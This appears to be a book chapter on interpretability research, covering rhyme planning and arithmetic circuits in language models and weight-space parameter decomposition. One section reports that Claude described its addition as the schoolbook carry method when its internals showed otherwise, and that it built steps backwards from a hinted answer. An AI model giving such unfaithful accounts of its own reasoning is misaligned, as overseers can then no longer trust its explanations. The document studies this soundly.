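GPT-2 small is tiny by later standards, and the name task requires only one prediction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a much larger commercial model, their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a task that takes a whole line of text. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

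The researchers expected Claude to improvise its rhymes. Claude produces one word at a time and is scored one word at a time in training, so it could write something sensible until the end of the line and only then choose a word that fits both the rhyme and the sense. In that case, the parts of the network that handle rhyme and those that handle meaning should combine at the last word.

To see which parts were involved, the researchers needed parts they could name, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a replacement model, which approximates the output of Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or text that is about to name a capital city. For each prompt, the researchers added error terms to make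 up the difference from the real activations, and they copied the attention patterns from Claude unchanged.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the replacement model processes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each arrow represents how much one feature contributes to another. The researchers delete weak nodes and arrows, then manually group features with similar meanings.

When prompted for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin that skips the state. The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California,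 Claude answered "Sacramento".

Contrary to their expectation, the graph for the couplet showed that the important features were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also affected the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helps lead the sentence towards an animal.

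Several interventions support this. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". Replacing the planned words with a "green" feature from another poem made the line more likely to end in "green", but only when they did it at the line break. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

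I find the 70 per cent success rate convincing even without a control, because hardly any poem about moonlight would end in "rabbit" by chance. The inserted words don't rhyme, so the feature is strong enough to override the rhyme. But one line that the researchers list among the successes ends in "a timid hare", so either they counted generously or the feature stands for something broader than the word. The insertions show only the effect of an artificial plan, so suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that Claude's own plan shaped the line it wrote.

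There are two reasons why a network trained on a score for single words might learn to plan. Later words draw on activations from earlier ones through attention, so training that reduces the loss on the last word of a line also adjusts the weights that act at the line break. And poets often have a rhyme in mind before they reach it, so a good guess at the rhyme helps to predict the words that lead up to it. This would explain the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found, though they did not study how it arose in training.

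Nobody had expected to find negative name movers in GPT-2, and Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude, a far larger model. Some features in Claude's late layers become active just before a particular word and then make that word less likely. There is one for "Austin" and one for "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence, but aren't sure of their exact role.

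### Gaps in the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may improvise the others, or the replacement model may lack features for the words Claude planned. The rhyme result therefore shows that Claude can plan a line, but not how often it does. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases they published capture only a small part of what the model does.

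The replacement model could also reach the same output as Claude by different steps. The researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness, and interventions do not always expose it. When they change a feature, they usually hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on other features before that layer will agree with the graph regardless of what Claude would have done. They therefore rely mainly on changes in Claude's actual output, such as a line that ends in "habit".

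Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap. The features at the line break can influence the last word only if attention carries information from one to the other. The graph takes this connection as given, so it shows what information passes along it but not why attention links the two places. In another example, in which Claude gives the opposite of "small" in several languages, a crucial step seems to work by changing where the attention heads attend, which the method cannot detect.

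## Arithmetic in language models

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) rejects two explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One is that the model has memorised the answer. The other is that it uses the method most people learn at school, which is to add the units to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the tens to get 9. If the model used this method, analysts would expect to find one part for units, one for carries and one for tens.

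Language models could plausibly memorise sums. Primozic's adder was too small to store a table of answers, but there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the publicly available models in these studies have at least six billion weights each. Most of these models also treat a number like 95 as a single token, so they have to produce it in one pass and cannot write the 5 before the 9.

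### Rules of thumb in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, mainly the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They used short arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

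A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers from layer 16 onwards write the answer. With every other component set to its average, this circuit scored 0.96 out of 1. The score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit could score 0.96 and still give a wrong answer a slightly higher logit.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep the score high. Many of them follow a rule that a person can recognise, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". For 36 + 59, suppose three neurons fire, one for results from 80 to 100, one for odd results and one for multiples of 5. Each raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and only 85 and 95 fit all three. A fourth neuron for results from 90 to 110 would raise the logit of 95 but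 not 85.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on sums that fitted the rule, and by less on sums that didn't. When they chose the neurons to suit each individual sum, drawing on several rules at once, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

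They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", the phrase Jennifer Lin and colleagues used for Othello-GPT. In Pythia it developed gradually during training, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method. The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Sums the model got wrong matched more rule neurons on average than sums it got right, so missing rules are not the problem. The neurons gave the right answer only slightly less total support when the model was wrong.

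### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something that looks much more like an algorithm, even though two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia, were the same as before. The third was Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, each preceded by a short instruction. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

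In their account, the model stores a number a as the value a itself and its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one circle, this would trace out a helix in which the height gives the size of the number and the angle gives its place in the cycle. To test the formula on GPT-J, they replaced the activations for the first number with values calculated from these nine quantities. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for the nine main directions found by a standard statistical method.

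"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the model represents numbers as angles on circles and adds them by adding the angles, as in the Clock account of networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of later layers turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves kept about 75 per cent of the performance.

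Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the middle step, which turns the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. The name "Clock" therefore goes beyond what they showed, since small networks with the same circles can combine the angles in other ways. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama less well than the other two models. For some other tasks in GPT-J, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix for the number did worse than the statistical baseline.

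When GPT-J answered an addition problem with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step, where the strongest wave in the logits usually has a period of 10 and so also promotes numbers that are 10 away from the right one. Dropped carries are an unlikely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units added up to 10 or more.

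### A rough size and a last digit

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used attribution graphs, the method that revealed the planned rhymes. The graph for 36 + 59 shows two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and the other works out its last digit exactly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, summarise the sum like this:

| Path | What it uses | Result |
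|---|---|---|
| approximate | the rough size of 36 and 59 | somewhere around 92 |
| exact | the last digits, 6 and 9 | ends in 5 |
| both together | | 95 |

The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so a rough estimate is enough. The account has no step for carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate is already of the whole sum. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been off by 10. GPT-J's most common errors are also off by 10, but GPT-J is a different model, and its errors have the other explanation just described.

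Memorisation is still part of the explanation, since both paths seem to rely on stored associations. These require far fewer entries than a table of complete sums, because there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 but only 100 pairs of last digits.

Claude also uses the stored pairs outside arithmetic. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is active in some academic citations, where the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the publication year ends in 5. When Anthropic's researchers swapped this feature for the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to get the last digit of the year.

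The account as a whole is harder to measure, because Anthropic gives no figure for how many sums Claude does this way.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

The schoolbook prediction does better in Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), *Modular Arithmetic*. ("Modular" here means made of separate modules, not involving remainders.) They studied OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and gave each model one solved example followed by a sum with three-digit numbers and a three-digit answer. In the main experiments, no sum involved a carry. All four models got at least 98.5 per cent right.

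Researchers looked for neurons that behave alike whenever one column contains the same digits, such as 7 + 1 in the units column. They then copied the activations of one column's neurons from one sum into another. If the units neurons affect only the units digit, copying their activations from 123 + 562 = 685 into 123 + 456 = 579 should change the answer from 579 to 575. The table shows how often the model's top answer changed as intended.

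| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because Baeumel and colleagues tried several thresholds for choosing the neurons and report the best for each column. When they copied the units neurons in the smaller Llama model, the probability of the original answer to the addition fell by 79 percentage points, but only 31 of those points went to the intended answer. Another 11 went to the answer with both the units and the tens changed, and about 30 went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two answers. The circuits are also large, together containing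 about 60 per cent of the neurons in an average layer. Even so, the intended answer gained far more than any other mixture, so the columns are at least partly separate.

In this account, when the model adds 36 + 59, the units circuit gets 5 from the 6 and 9, and the tens circuit gets 8 from the 3 and 5. These two circuits alone would give 85, so something else has to change the 8 to a 9 to produce the correct answer, 95.

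Baeumel and colleagues looked for the missing carry in a separate experiment. They started from 347 + 231 = 578 and copied in the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If these neurons also held the carry, the answer should be 582. In tests like this, the model mostly moved towards the answer without the carry, here 572. Baeumel and colleagues suspect a separate mechanism handles carries, but have not found it.

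Gemma works differently because it writes one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds. When it is about to write the first digit, most neurons in its late layers respond to the hundreds column, fewer respond to the tens, and none respond to the units. This is the reverse of the order taught at school, but it suits writing the hundreds first, since the tens affect that digit only through a carry.

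### One adder for sums, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. Language models represent months and weekdays in circles, so a shorter route would be to move halfway round a circle of twelve.

The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, and gave it ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model got 82 per cent of the months right, 92 per cent of the weekdays and 97 per cent of the hours. The researchers then searched for small sets of directions in the activations that carried the inputs and the result, and used them to patch between tasks. The model combined the inputs at layer 18 in every task.

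Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Copying in this direction worked for over 60 per cent of the months questions, and the model never answered with a month. It also distinguished totals of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March.

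Some of the mistakes happen after the addition. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching often revealed the correct total of 30. Among the months questions that the model got wrong, the correct total appeared in 63 per cent of the tests. How the model converts totals into months is still unknown. Queloz and Beckmann describe the conversion as taking a remainder on division by 12, but the model is bad at this when asked to do it directly. It may instead have learned, for example, that 14 goes with February.

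Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent when Feucht and colleagues switched these neurons off, but only to 86 per cent when they switched off the rest of the layer instead. That smaller drop came mostly from sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups that follow waves of different periods. The table shows where 36, 59 and their sum lie in each cycle.

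| Period | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The longest cycle alone could identify 95 among the numbers below 100, but 95 and 96 are less than 4 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the cycle of 2, and removing the two neurons with that period moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. The longest cycle also can't distinguish 14 from 114, which fits the strange answers in the patching experiment.

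The periods probably come from writing numbers in base 10. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on addition in different bases. Probes could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from the base-10 model, and by 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 model, but did no better than chance on a base-16 model. One conjecture is that this happens because 10 and 15 are each the product of two smaller numbers that share no prime factor, while 16 is not.

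Feucht and colleagues also steered the model towards a chosen total by changing only these waves. This worked for all the tasks, but they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, so other information must also help determine the answer.

### Which accounts conflict

Several of these accounts probably describe the same neurons. For example, one neuron responds to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues treat it as a rule of thumb, but its activity also follows a wave of period 5. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 could be responding to the crest of a much longer wave. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules of thumb are fragments of their digit circuits. In a small, informal check, they found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

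How organised the collection is remains in dispute. In Llama, neurons of the same period write to the same pair of directions, and their contributions add up to an arrow that points to the right position in the cycle. At least in layer 18, then, the rules are more closely related than the word "bag" suggests. The two paths in Claude also resemble a division into short and long waves, since short waves fix the last digit and long ones give the size, but this doesn't show that Claude uses the same waves as Llama.

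The different neuron counts conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different selection criteria. Feucht and colleagues picked neurons in one layer that write strongly to the directions for the result. Baeumel and colleagues picked any neuron in the later layers that responds reliably to a digit, including many that may hardly affect the answer.

Llama may also supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each of its feed-forward neurons has two sets of input weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

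activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the input and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. A neuron that reads one number through g and the other through u can multiply them, as the Clock requires. About 17 of the 28 neurons do this for months, weekdays and hours. For ordinary sums, though, all 28 read both numbers through both sets of weights, so how they combine 36 and 59 is less clear.

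The accounts conflict most clearly over carries. Independent digit circuits should produce an 8 for the tens digit of 36 + 59 and then correct it to 9, while a wave of period 100 gives 95 directly. In the patched sum from the carry experiment, a model that combines a rough size of 578 with a last digit of 2 should answer 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is. Independent columns give 572, and the results mostly favoured answers without the carry. But in other sums the answer without the carry is also the closer one, so both accounts predict it. Sorting the sums by which answer is closer would be a fairer test.

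A model may also use several methods at once, which is how Queloz and Beckmann interpret much of this evidence. In that case, each group could be right about part of the model. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to test them on the same sums and the same model, with the same measure of success, but so far each study has used its own. The same difficulty arises in formal tests of rival explanations, even for much smaller networks.

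### What Claude said about its method

When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the schoolbook method and said it had carried the 1. The graph shows no such step. A reader who relied on Claude's explanation would have concluded that it used the schoolbook method, as predicted, and missed the two paths.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating people's explanations, which often mention carrying. It had to learn to do them "in its head" without such guidance, because the text it imitated describes how people add, not how a transformer does. Claude's explanation is a correct way to reach 95 and a good imitation of human text, but it misdescribes what happened inside the model.

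Claude's written steps sometimes match its internal computation. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its features included one for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because their method misses so much. The evidence is stronger in problems where they gave Claude a hint about the answer. There they could see it working backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested number.

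## Dividing a whole network into parts

In all the studies of addition, researchers chose a set of sums and then looked for the parts of the model that produce the answers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reversed this order. They first divided the weight matrices in a small language model's layers into about 10,000 pieces, without choosing a task, and then investigated what the pieces do. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, led the work.

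The team trained its own model on part of The Pile, a large public text collection. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. More than half of these are in the table that turns tokens into activations, and the team did not divide that table. The other 28 million or so make up 24 weight matrices, six in each layer.

### Why neurons, heads and layers are poor parts

Analysts usually start with neurons, attention heads and layers because these are easy to list. But a typical neuron in a language model has no single meaning, and a layer performs many functions at once. Heads look more promising, since Wang and colleagues could assign a function to each of the 26 heads they studied in GPT-2. However, several heads can share the same function.

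In the second layer of the Goodfire model, several heads attend strongly to recent tokens. One puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so an analyst would naturally label it a previous-token head. A head attends to a position when the "query" from the current token matches the "key" from that position, and separate weight matrices compute the two. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together produce the attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. This pair of pieces therefore does a single job that is spread across heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

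The replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude, a kind of transcoder, avoids the problem of neurons with several meanings. But its artificial features are not made of Claude's own weights, so they do not show which weights to change to alter a behaviour. Dividing the weights themselves would show this, and the same method works on both attention and feed-forward layers.

### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

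The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each u and each v is a list of numbers, and each product uvᵀ is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind. Given activations x, it measures how far x points along v, which is a single number, and writes that multiple of u to the output:

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u.

There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. The matrix M from the two-layer example, which turned a and b into a + b and a − b, has at least two natural ones:

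- Dividing it by output, one piece reads a + b and writes it to the first neuron, and the other reads a − b and writes it to the second.
- Dividing it by input, one piece reads a and adds it to both neurons, and the other reads b, adds it to the first neuron and subtracts it from the second.

Both pairs add up to M exactly, so choosing between them requires looking at the inputs as well as the weights. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, as with a = 5 and b = 0, the division by input needs one piece at a time and the division by output needs both. If a always equals b, a − b is always zero, so the division by output needs only one piece.

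Bushnaq and colleagues make four demands on the pieces:

- They add up to the original weights. A remainder, Δ, holds whatever the pieces miss, and training keeps it small.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Anyone can remove the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third demand does most of the work. A separate network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how important each piece is to the model's output at each token, from g = 0 (removable) to g = 1 (necessary). The researchers then multiply every piece by a factor m, which can lie anywhere between its g and 1:

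W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1.

Δ also gets a factor between 0 and 1. A necessary piece stays as it is, while an unnecessary one can be present at any strength. The model with the weights W′ should give nearly the same predictions as the original, whatever the factors are. Training also penalises high values of g, so that as many pieces as possible become removable.

Removing all the unnecessary pieces at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a word's logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unnecessary under the weaker test, even though removing either one alone changes the output. The method could also pass the weaker test by creating a separate narrow piece for every context and switching on one at a time. Under the third demand, the other narrow pieces may also be present, and they would make the output too large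 and point it in the wrong direction.

A rank-one piece can still combine unrelated functions. If two unrelated pieces write to the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. A further penalty discourages such mergers by growing slightly faster than linearly with how often the model needs a piece. Even so, some pieces still seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activations pointed along v or against it.

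### From attributions to an adversary

Dan Braun and colleagues began this approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with that method. Every component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. Researchers had to decide in advance how many components an input should use. The method also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

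The stochastic version introduced the rank-one pieces and the separate network that estimates importance. It picks each factor m at random between g and 1, so a long training run covers many combinations of removals. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that the older method could hardly handle.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended this version to transformers. They tried it on GPT-2 small with only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The method found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the few in the first feed-forward layer that responded to only one of the athletes made GPT-2 much less likely to name that athlete's sport. It could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the pieces seem to connect the athlete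 to the sport but not the sport to the athlete.

Random removals mostly test typical combinations of pieces, whose errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 pieces are considered unnecessary, but 50 of them each raise a logit by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Scaling each piece by a random factor between 0 and 1 usually shifts the logit by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that raise the logit lowers it by 5, which is enough to change almost any prediction.

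The 2026 version therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the factors step by step within the permitted range to make the model's output as wrong as possible. Training then changes the pieces and the importance estimates so that even these removals add little error.

### How much of the model survives

The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. The model needs an average of 205 per token, or about 2 per cent of those in use. The table shows how well the pieces predict text without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

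| Pieces present | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two columns give rather different impressions. A loss of 2.94 means that the typical probability for the right token is only about a fifth lower than in the original model. But models improve most early in training and slowly after that, so a drop of a fifth is equivalent to losing nearly nine-tenths of the training. The pieces identified as necessary therefore reproduce a weaker model than the one under study.

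The longer the adversary searches, the further the predictions move from the original's. After 20 steps, they differed by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, where zero means a perfect match. After 80 steps the figure was 3.84, and after 320 it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more, though they add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The model therefore meets the third demand only against an adversary that searches briefly.

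They also compared their pieces with two kinds of transcoder by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the pieces raised the loss less under all three ways of counting parts. This comparison favours the pieces, though, because they had trained the pieces to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, the pieces no longer had a clear lead. The transcoders did well mainly on the objective used to train them, while the pieces generalised better to other objectives.

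A stronger argument for the pieces is that their number doesn't depend on how many the researchers allow. When the capacity was varied from half to four times that of the main run, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. The number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity, partly because broad features split into narrower ones. If a method always fills its capacity, we can learn little about the network from the number of parts it finds.

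### What the pieces do

Many pieces have a recognisable job. One query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to the word "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "it seems". This is useful because the text after these phrases tends to differ from the text after "she is". But the pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model would have better detectors.

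To see how pieces combine, the researchers looked at the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One would expect the model to compute that a possessive is likely, retrieve the earlier word "princess" and represent princesses as female. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that would keep "her" likely while an adversary interfered with the others. The search left 150 pieces, and the researchers then followed the strongest connections.

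One route starts at "princess". Pieces in the first feed-forward layer pass on a signal for femaleness, and the last attention layer copies it to the position of "lost". The copying comes from the model's general tendency to attend to the previous token and involves no special step for finding the crown's owner. When the researchers removed the piece that delivers the signal, the model's top prediction became "his". The other route starts at "lost". Pieces that respond to verbs activate a piece in the third feed-forward layer that makes a pronoun more likely.

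Without the adversary, the same search found only six pieces, almost exactly the main ones on these two routes. The table shows how likely "her" was with each set.

| Treatment of all other pieces | 150 pieces | 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| strengths chosen by the adversary | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces are sufficient in the sense used for circuits so far. They favour "her" more strongly than the full model, which gives it only 0.586, because they leave out everything that supports other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a small sufficient circuit can be a misleading account of a computation, and that much of the research on circuits has this problem. This is a fair warning, but the adversarial test is severe. It can keep a part that favours another word and remove whatever normally suppresses that part, a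 state that the intact model never enters. The collapse shows that the six pieces do not guarantee "her", but not how much each of the other 144 contributes on this sentence. Nobody has explained what most of those 144 do.

The circuit for the corresponding sentence about a prince has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit. Its six-piece version was less specific to one gender and predicted "his" when run on the princess sentence. The model may therefore treat "his" as the default and need a signal to override it, whereas most people would have expected matching routes for the two genders. Another circuit, which closes the angle bracket in "<u, v>", has 158 pieces.

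The team also rewrote some of the model's weights by hand, as a proof of concept, to change how it predicts emotions. They describe the interactions between pieces more crudely than the pieces themselves. Each connection in a circuit is a single number calculated for one prompt, although the interactions are nonlinear and may differ on another prompt. They consider a better description of these interactions an important next step.

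### Decomposing only the part of interest

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing, even for one this small. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes a version of the method that takes less computing because it decomposes only what the model uses on a chosen kind of text.

They train the pieces on the chosen text and on general text in parallel. On the chosen text, the adversary can remove the remainder Δ as well, so the pieces have to reproduce the output by themselves. On general text, Δ stays fully on and takes over every mechanism that the chosen text doesn't need. Training without the general text would be simpler, but nothing would determine how the pieces behave on other inputs. When Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this, the pieces produced the right outputs on the chosen text, but removing any of them damaged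 the model's predictions on other text.

They applied the method to Goodfire's four-layer model, using CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, as the chosen text. This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English, it mostly predicted "the". One piece responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, so its response evidently depends on the kind of code.

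Their most convincing experiment is an edit to a larger, 12-layer model. The model correctly completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 pieces for the two prompts, some of which mattered for only one prompt. Each piece reads along v and writes along u. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the u's of a numpy piece and a pandas piece, rescaled them and left the v's unchanged. They did this for one pair in an attention layer and one pair in the feed-forward layer that follows it.

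The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick a lucky success out of many attempts. Training had never rewarded pieces for surviving such an exchange, so the exchange is a better test than another removal. The edit requires knowing both what a piece detects and what it contributes, so it comes close to the strongest of the three grades of recovery. But a short memorised phrase is an easy target, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out, and the model is only about as large as GPT-2 small.

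They also tested whether the method finds the same pieces each time it is run. Two targeted runs on the import prompts, from different random starts, gave closely matching pieces. In full decompositions of the same model, the best matches between two runs had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where identical pieces would score 1. Unrelated directions would score far lower, so the runs partly agree, but the list of 9,972 pieces depends partly on the run that produced it. Because the method looks for the fewest sufficient pieces, it could also miss one of the mechanisms when a network does the same job in two ways, as GPT-2 does with its backup heads.

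### Subnetworks for subtasks

All of this assumes that networks have separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and say that it could not be decomposed otherwise. Some researchers design training to encourage separable parts, but ordinary training isn't designed to do this.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested whether separate parts arise anyway. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images show a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could solve the task with one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or it could learn to recognize the combination without separating the two.

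The researchers looked for an "inside" detector by freezing the trained network and finding a small subset of its weights that could judge "inside" by itself. They then tested this subnetwork, and the network without it, on two kinds of problem.

| Odd image | What the problem tests | Subnetwork alone should | Network without it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| touching but not inside | inside | succeed | fail |
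| inside but not touching | touching | fail | succeed |

If the network had learned only the combination, both would do about equally well on the two kinds of problem.

Lepori and colleagues ran the test on image networks with three pairs of rules, and on a small BERT model with rules of grammatical agreement, such as that a singular subject takes a singular verb. Most results suggested separate parts, though few showed a perfectly clean separation. In a task that combined whether shapes touch with how many there are, the network seemed to have a compact part for touching but to spread its handling of number more widely.

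Searching millions of weights for a subset that does a job could produce a detector that the network never had, so the researchers repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three of their results for image networks, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from the results for random networks, but the others did. BERT models trained on ordinary text before learning the task showed separate parts more consistently than those that started from random weights, but earlier training didn't help the image networks.

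The researchers also trained the image networks without dropout, because dropout makes networks more robust to losing a part. Separation might therefore be harder to detect in networks trained with dropout. Unlike parameter decomposition, this test can only find subtasks that someone has already thought of. A network that divided the problem in an unexpected way might look as if it had no parts.

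### Separation without specialised neurons

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla argue that researchers have often looked for separate parts in the wrong place. They distinguish three grades of modularity by how much a network's activations must be transformed before two functions separate. The example below again uses a network that holds two numbers, 5 and 6, where one function needs the 5 and the other the 6.

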